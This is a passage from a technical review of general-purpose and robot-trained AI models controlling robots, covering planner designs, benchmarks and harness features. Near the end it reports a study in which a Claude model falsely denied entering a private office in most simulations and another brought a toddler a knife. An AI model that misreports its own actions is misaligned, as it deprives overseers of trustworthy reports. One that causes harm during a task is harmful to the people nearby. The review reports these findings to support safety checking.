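The planner calls the action model as a tool. This resembles the loop on Mobipick, but the planner can give any instruction in ordinary language instead of choosing from eight skills. If a user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the planner can look up the itinerary and weather forecast, then send the instruction "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The action model splits this into steps that take a few seconds each, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe. It may then write smaller steps, such as "move the gripper to the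 left", before it outputs the motor commands.

In one run, Apptronik's Apollo humanoid was packing objects into a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. The action model's next thought was to pick up the bottle with the left hand. The planner didn't have to report the failure, because the bottle was visible in the action model's next image.

#### Thinking on and off

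The Gemini Robotics team ran the action model with its thinking switched on and off, and found that thinking brought a "sizable improvement" on tasks with several steps, such as sorting clothes by colour. They measured progress, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. Both conditions used the same trained model, so the benefit came from writing the thoughts at run time. This supports Chen and colleagues' result on the real arm more than their result in simulation. But if the model had little practice at moving without writing a thought first, it would do badly with thinking off for that reason alone.

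According to the team, thinking breaks a hard translation into two easier ones. The model first turns an image and a command such as "sort the clothes" into a simple instruction, using what it learned from text and images before it controlled a robot. It then turns that instruction into a movement.

Longer reasoning improved the planner's answers to questions about images and videos more than its ability to point at the right spot in an image. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning can help planning but hurt precise actions such as alignment.

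#### Adding a separate planner

The action model's own thoughts were not enough for longer tasks. On eight tasks with two kinds of two-armed robot, the action model's progress scores were at most 44% when it worked alone with thinking on. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner, the scores were often near 80%. Some tasks required a web search, for example to choose food for someone with a nut allergy. The action model is smaller and specialised in movement, so the gap reflects the planner's greater knowledge and tools as well as its reasoning.

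The choice of planner also mattered. The team replaced the original planner with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model without the extra robotics training, and sorted the failures by cause.

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action model couldn't do the step | 13% | 9% |
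| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Better planning accounts for nearly three quarters of the improvement. Movement failures also fell, even though the action model was the same, perhaps because the better planner gave instructions that were easier to carry out. With the better planner, movement caused as many failures as planning.

A model must judge quickly whether a robot has finished a step. When the team tested models on recordings of robots at work, many took so long to judge an image that the robot had already moved on.

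### Gemini Robotics 2 and the factory test

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) announced a second version, which also combines a planner with an action model. The new action model controls a humanoid's whole body, while the previous one controlled only the upper body. The planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 2, which also flew drones in DroneCATS, can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster, and does not compare the system with a version that has thinking switched off.

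The new planner is better at judging when something has happened. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports 91.3% accuracy at finding key moments in a video, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. A one-second error could make a robot overfill a cup of coffee, though it doesn't matter when the robot is moving between shelves.

Movement remains weaker than reasoning on difficult tasks. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the humanoid picked up objects successfully 76.3% of the time from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and 45.7% from the floor. It succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, presumably because the threads have to line up. Noticing the failure and trying again might fix this if the robot hasn't dropped the bulb, but a better plan would not.

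*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the next action model on November 10, 2026. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), success rates rose by 30% to 100% over the earlier baseline, depending on the task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. If these are relative gains, a 100% rise could mean going from a 40% success rate to 80%.

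The same report describes a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. An Apollo 2 humanoid took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. A Gemini Robotics-ER model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96% of the time. According to 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of additional training had greatly improved the model and that performance dropped only slightly on the real line.

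This is a strong result for a humanoid in a working factory, but Google DeepMind has not disclosed the number of trials, how long the task took or how fast the line was moving. Both 24 successes in 25 attempts and 960 in 1,000 would give 96%, but the smaller test would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 80%. It also matters what counted as one attempt. If each attempt was a single bracket, a container of ten would be completely right only about two thirds of the time ($0.96^{10} \approx 66\%$) unless the planner caught the mistakes.

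The robot also had extra training and a repetitive task. Chen and colleagues found that a model could drop its written reasoning with little loss under those conditions. Running the same line with the action model's thinking switched off would show whether the written thoughts are worth the time they take.

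## How well general-purpose models control robots now

Google DeepMind trains its Gemini Robotics models on robot data. Other researchers control robots with general-purpose models, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, without training them further. A harness supplies the camera images and commands. Each test uses its own robot, harness and scoring rules, so a score of 60% means something different on each.

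### A wheeled robot in an office

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) tested six models on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray but no arms. They ran the robot in what they call a simple ReAct-style loop, with actions such as driving a set distance, taking a photo, going to a point on the map, sending a message or waiting. Existing software handled the steering, so the scores mostly measure planning.

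The job was to deliver butter. Each model tried five parts of the job separately and then the whole job, five times each. For comparison, three people drove the robot with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of six models | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100 | 63 | 100 |
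| Work out which package holds the butter | 40 | 43 | 100 |
| Notice that the user has left their desk | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait until the user has taken the butter | 20 | 10 | 67 |
| Reach the kitchen in drives of at most 4 metres | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Do the whole delivery in 15 minutes | 40 | 27 | 100 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 40%, Claude Opus 4.1 37%, GPT-5 30%, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 27%, Grok 4 23% and Llama 4 Maverick 7%. The humans averaged 95%. With 30 runs per model, Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over Claude is a single run. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that training for embodied reasoning did not help, because Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro. But that gap is only four runs, or about one standard error, which is too small to show whether the training helped.

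The gap between models and humans is far too large to be chance. In the absence task, the robot arrived at an empty desk, and the model only had to ask where the user was or keep looking, but no model did either in 30 runs. In one run of the waiting task, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its dock six seconds later. The loop was working in both cases, since the model could take photos and read messages, but the model did not use them to check whether the delivery had succeeded.

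Other failures came from poor spatial reasoning. When each drive was limited to 4 metres, models repeatedly chose points on a straight line to the kitchen, through the walls. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest on this task, at 60%, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck, because failed attempts happened to let the robot drift around the corner. In the package task, Claude correctly suspected that a paper grocery bag was the right package and tried to turn for a better view. It turned too far, overcorrected, wrote that it was lost and returned to base. The run counted as a failure, although checking a guess before answering is usually sensible.

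During development, the charging dock malfunctioned, and the harness kept prompting Claude Sonnet 3.5 to dock. After the first two failures, the model sensibly recommended that a person check the dock. After about twenty more, it was writing pages of text about an existential crisis, including a musical about docking. Each passage was added to the context for the next, which probably encouraged more of the same. A harness that stopped the loop and called a person after a few failures would have prevented this. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the behavior with newer models.

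### A simulated humanoid

Newer models have replaced all six in that test. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), a company's own index of robot benchmarks, ranks general language models first and second, ahead of every system built specifically for robot control. On five benchmarks that Playground has tracked since January 2025, the best system succeeded in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of the tasks by November 2026, up from 25% three months earlier. That share had risen by only eight percentage points in the year before that.

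Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes the firm's November 2026 test, AA-Robotics-Sim, in which a model controls a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model works in a coding harness, so it acts mostly by writing and running programs.

For each of ten tasks, the model gets five practice episodes in different scenes. The harness then deletes everything except the files the model wrote, such as notes and code. The model attempts the task in ten new scenes, starting each time from a fresh copy of those files. The room, lighting and task details all change between scenes.

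An episode scores 100 for full success and less for partial progress. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Score | Successes (of 100) | Average score of failed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 | 25 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 | 22 |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads because it finished more episodes. In its failed episodes, it got no further than Claude Fable 5.2 did in its own. The 18-point difference in success rate would be about 2.6 standard errors if the episodes were independent. But all ten episodes of a task start from the same notes, so one lucky discovery during practice could help in all of them. This makes the ranking less certain than it would be with the same number of independent episodes.

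Difficulty varied widely between tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without disturbing the packages. Most models could usually play a given melody on a toy piano. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing the piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Those three tasks and navigation account for 40 of its 61 successes.

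In 90 episodes, ten for each of nine models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. Both tasks required gripping an awkward or soft object and getting it through an opening, and five practice episodes weren't enough to learn how. The models had little trouble working out what to do, since a dish on a table has an obvious destination.

#### Physical arms

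Artificial Analysis released an earlier test, AA-Robotics, in October 2026, in which models controlled physical robot arms in its laboratory. A separate trial with a real arm shows the same split between easy and precise movements. According to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The block could be several centimetres off and still land in the bowl, but the puzzle piece had to be placed almost exactly.

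Anthropic similarly found that its Claude models of mid-2026 had trouble moving a beach ball precisely with a robot dog.

### Calling skills on a real humanoid

In AA-Robotics-Sim, the model has to work out how to move the hands. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford and Caltech, instead gave a physical Unitree G1 robot a set of ready-made skills. The team wanted to know whether a robot still needs a trained action model between the planner and its skills, like the one in Gemini Robotics. GPT Astra calls the skills directly, reads whether each one worked, and chooses the next. The basic design is the same as Mobipick's, but HomeBody adds images and a richer memory of the room.

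The robot first explores the room. Astra chooses where it should look, and the harness saves camera images, laser scans and positions. Astra then uses these records to build a 3D copy of the room in a simulator. The copy and the saved images give the model information about things the robot's camera can't currently see.

The skills include walking to a location, picking up an object, placing it, and opening a drawer. To pick something up, the model selects the object in the camera image, and the skill carries out the pickup. The drawer skill lines the hand up with the handle, hooks the handle, and walks the robot backwards. Skills can also retry by themselves.

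Huh and colleagues demonstrate two tasks in a kitchen that the robot had not seen before. In one, it gathers coffee bags on the kitchen island and throws away spoiled milk and juice cartons. In the other, a user who has forgotten their medicine asks the robot to fetch it and throw away a bad carton. The medicine is out of sight, so the model searches the stored images for the right drawer. The robot opens the drawer, hands over the medicine and then throws away the carton.

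These demonstrations show that a general model can combine walking, searching and grasping on a real humanoid without extra training for that kitchen. They don't measure how often it succeeds. They also don't show whether the 3D copy was necessary, which would require a comparison with the same robot using only its saved images. The robot is also slow. The video of it taking an object out of a drawer is sped up by up to 14 times.

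### Which commands and measurements to give the model

A general-purpose model can control a robot by choosing from a list of motions, steering the hand directly, or writing a program. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared these options on a two-armed robot at the company Toloka. Toloka ran this small test itself, with 20 scenes at each level of difficulty. In the simple version, the robot had to put the only object into the only container. In the hard version, it had to pick the right object out of three and put it into the right one of two containers.

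| How GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot | Simple version (%) | Hard version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose ready-made motions from text descriptions | 25 | – |
| Wrote a conventional control program in advance | 60 | 30 |
| Steered from camera images | – | 90 |

Direct visual control did far better on the hard version than choosing ready-made motions did on the simple one. It cost about $5 per episode and needed adjustments for the model's delays. The program was good at identifying objects but failed on unusual shapes such as clamps, because Astra had to anticipate every shape when writing it.

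HomeBody uses ready-made skills successfully, so the result doesn't mean that they are a bad idea. Toropov's comparison changed both the commands and what the model could see. A model that reads only a text description can't detect that the gripper is slightly to one side of the object, so it can't correct the error.

#### Adding measurements

Even a model that can see the scene may misjudge distances. *Robo-Harness K1* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.7 Flash correctly named the bowl to move and the plate to put it on. The model then moved the gripper back and forth across 14 centimetres in six consecutive calls, describing each move as centring the gripper over the bowl.

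The K1 harness gives the model tools for measuring. They return the outline of a named object, the position of a point, the displacement between two objects, or possible ways to grasp something, both as text and as marks drawn on the camera image. The model then moves the arm, reads how far the arm actually moved, and measures again if necessary.

K1 converts a pixel into a position much as the pointing agent in DroneCATS did, but it gets the distance from a depth camera rather than from the model. Suppose a bowl appears 90 pixels to the right of the image's centre and the camera's focal length is 600 pixels. At a measured depth of 0.80 metres, the bowl is $90/600 \times 0.80 = 0.12$ metres to the right. If the model estimated the depth as 1.00 metre instead, it would place the bowl 3 centimetres too far to the right and 20 centimetres too far away, and the gripper would miss it.

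Li and colleagues tested two models on 60 simulated tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes the positions of objects or the task itself to detect robots that have memorised a scene. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Camera images only | With K1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16.7 | 71.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.3 | 93.3 |

Both gains are far larger than chance would explain. But K1 also benefits from a check that a real robot would lack. When the model declares the task finished, the simulator verifies this and lets the model continue if it isn't. Without K1, a wrong declaration ended the run, which caused 17 of Gemini's 50 failures. Li and colleagues tested the two features separately with Gemini, on 30 episodes in each of two simulators.

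| Measuring tools | Check when the model says it has finished | LIBERO-PRO (%) | RoboTwin, two arms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Yes | No | 30.0 | 6.7 |
| No | Yes | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Yes | Yes | 70.0 | 30.0 |

The measuring tools alone added 20 points on LIBERO-PRO. The rest of the improvement required both features, because a signal that the task is unfinished helps only if the model can also detect what is wrong. Getting the full benefit on a real robot therefore requires a reliable way to check the result, such as a final check by a separate vision system.

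The most useful measuring feature runs automatically. After each movement, the harness updates the positions of points that the model measured earlier. When Li and colleagues removed this feature and the related tools, success on LIBERO-PRO fell from 70% to 40%. Positions also become outdated in Mobipick, but its prompt relies on the model to remember to look again. Having software update them automatically seems better.

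With K1, Gemini also completed eight of nine trials on a real arm, compared with one of nine when it had only images and basic movement commands. The exact success rates are uncertain with so few trials, but a gap this large would occur by chance well under 1% of the time. In one of the bowl trials, a person checked whether the task was complete and advised on the gripper's units, so not every trial was fully autonomous.

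Measurements did not solve the problem of precise contact. In another simulator, Gemini with K1 lifted and stacked cubes in every trial, but it fitted a nut in only 60% of trials with the same arm and passed an object between two arms in 5%. On 24 kitchen tasks with a moving base, it succeeded in 22% of episodes. In one failed run, although the measurements showed that a plate was 6.7 centimetres out of place, the model kept ordering small corrections that barely moved the plate until the run ended. The earliest ReAct agents also repeated actions that weren't working.

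#### Feedback and memory

新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports on RoboColiseum, a simulated test in which four general-purpose models used the same harness. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% and GPT-6 Astra 75.99%, which is effectively a tie. The general-purpose models beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and understanding space. All four did worse than a specialised policy called Paimon at more complicated movements, such as opening doors and pouring.

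RoboColiseum also tested the system with parts of the harness removed. Without reports of how far each movement had missed its target, the model's success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, which might be a difference of only one run in ten. The effect on effort was clearer. The average number of decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6 and the time from 33 to 58 minutes. Without a record of earlier steps, the robot put blocks into a box in two of four layouts instead of all four. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept trying the same placement.

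However, more history can also make a model perform worse. Li and colleagues found that Gemini with K1 succeeded in 15 of 18 cases with only the current images, and in 11 or 12 when the context also included images from three or four earlier steps. Recent text was more useful, as the model needed 33 calls on average with the last eight exchanges in its context, compared with about 70 with only the last one or two. Old images show objects where they used to be, while the model can read in a text record what it has already tried.

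The harness can also make up for a lack of high-level commands. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes CaP-Agent0, an agent that writes robot programs from basic commands and has a supervising agent combine several candidate solutions. On four of seven tasks, its programs matched or beat those written by people.

### Whether success means following the instruction

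A robot can succeed without using its instruction at all. If the only things on a table are a cup and a saucer, a robot that always puts cups on saucers will look obedient. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measured how often this shortcut is available. For a set of training tasks, they calculated

$$H = \sum_s \frac{K_s}{K}\log_2 K_s$$

where $K_s$ is the number of tasks that share starting scene $s$, and $K$ is the total number of tasks. If every scene has only one task, $H$ is zero and the instruction is unnecessary. For four standard sets of tasks from LIBERO, the benchmark that LIBERO-PRO modifies, $H$ is 0.88 bits, equivalent to fewer than two equally likely tasks per scene. RoboFollow's own 75 tasks share six scenes, which gives 3.78 bits, or about 14 tasks per scene.

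Guo and colleagues trained nine robot policies on these scenes. They then changed the layout, the instruction or both, but the new tasks required only movements the policies had already learned. They scored intent (whether the robot went for the right thing) separately from task completion. The table shows averages over four kinds of scene for π0.5, the policy with the highest overall scores.

| Test | Intent (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
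|---|---|---|
| As in training | 92 | 90 |
| Objects in swapped positions | 56 | 50 |
| New combinations of familiar words | 39 | 27 |
| Both changes | 36 | 23 |

A robot policy that scored 90% in the usual kind of test often went for the wrong object, or took the wrong route to the right one, when the wording of its instructions changed. The share of attempts in which it tried to do what was asked fell nearly as much as the share it completed, so clumsy movement can't explain most of the drop. The policy did use language, since its average completion rate fell from 47% to 5% with an empty instruction, but it apparently treated each sentence as a label for a memorised task. In a small trial on a real robot, π0.5 completed 20 of 40 attempts with instructions from its training and 6 of 40 with new ones, although the new instructions may also have been harder.

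Using a language model with better scene understanding did not fix this. Qwen3-VL correctly answered 19 of 20 questions about one of the scenes, but a robot policy trained on top of it still chose badly when the objects moved.

All of these policies had extra training on robot movements, so the results don't show that a general model in a ReAct loop has the same weakness. Some evidence suggests it doesn't. On the LIBERO-PRO cases with a changed task, Gemini with K1 averaged 80%, whereas the published scores for π0.5 average less than 1%. Gemini had depth measurements and π0.5 did not, but a lack of depth would not explain why π0.5 did much better (25%) when only the positions changed. AA-Robotics-Sim also guards against the shortcut in some tasks, because the melody, the chess puzzle and the target shelf differ between scenes and a model that ignored them would fail.

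General models, by contrast, may follow the instruction and still do the wrong thing. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, once as written scenarios and once in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, despite knowing or suspecting that it had. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these are not rates to expect in a home, but the false denials are a reason to check a robot's report against its sensor log.

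### Where the gains come from

Li and colleagues' results on LIBERO-PRO are the best available comparison of how much the model and the harness each contribute. With camera images only, replacing Gemini 3.7 Flash with GPT-6 Astra raised the score by 47 points. Keeping Gemini and adding K1 raised it by 55. A better harness can therefore improve results as much as a much stronger model, at least when the simulator checks the result. The gains overlap because K1 supplies measurements that Astra could already partly estimate from the images.

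Measuring also takes time. Astra made 46 calls and took 7.3 minutes per episode with K1, compared with 25 calls and 4.5 minutes without it. The extra time did no harm in the simulator, which paused during every call, but it might on a real robot among people.

Practice is harder to separate from the other two. In AA-Robotics-Sim every model practises, so the scores combine skill at controlling the robot with skill at writing useful notes. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes Astra painting the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. The results were very good after five iterations, which suggests that repeated attempts matter, but this is only one example.

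Training gives a cleaner comparison because the model and harness stay the same. Qwen3.5, with 9 billion parameters, initially completed no LIBERO-PRO tasks with K1. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on 107 successful runs by Gemini, much as Yao and colleagues had fine-tuned small PaLM models on successful ReAct runs. It then succeeded in 44% of cases with familiar tasks and new starting positions, and in 14% with new tasks. OpenVLA, trained on movements from the same runs, scored 30% and 0%. Learning when to measure and how to use the result apparently transfers to new tasks better than learning the movements, although 14% is only five successes in 36.

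None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the written thoughts. Sharrock and colleagues had every model reason before it acted. In K1, each call includes a short note of the evidence, the intended movement and the expected result, which is effectively a ReAct thought. Li and colleagues removed the tools, the completion check and parts of the history, but they kept the notes. When they shortened the text history, they removed old notes, measurements and commands together, so the loss of any of these could explain the extra calls that followed.

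The drone experiments did compare versions with and without thoughts, and the results were mixed. Li and colleagues could easily run a similar test with K1 by repeating the same 60 tasks with the notes removed, and again with meaningless notes of the same length. They would also need to set the models' built-in reasoning to its lowest level, because a model that reasons privately before each call may lose little when it stops writing the note.
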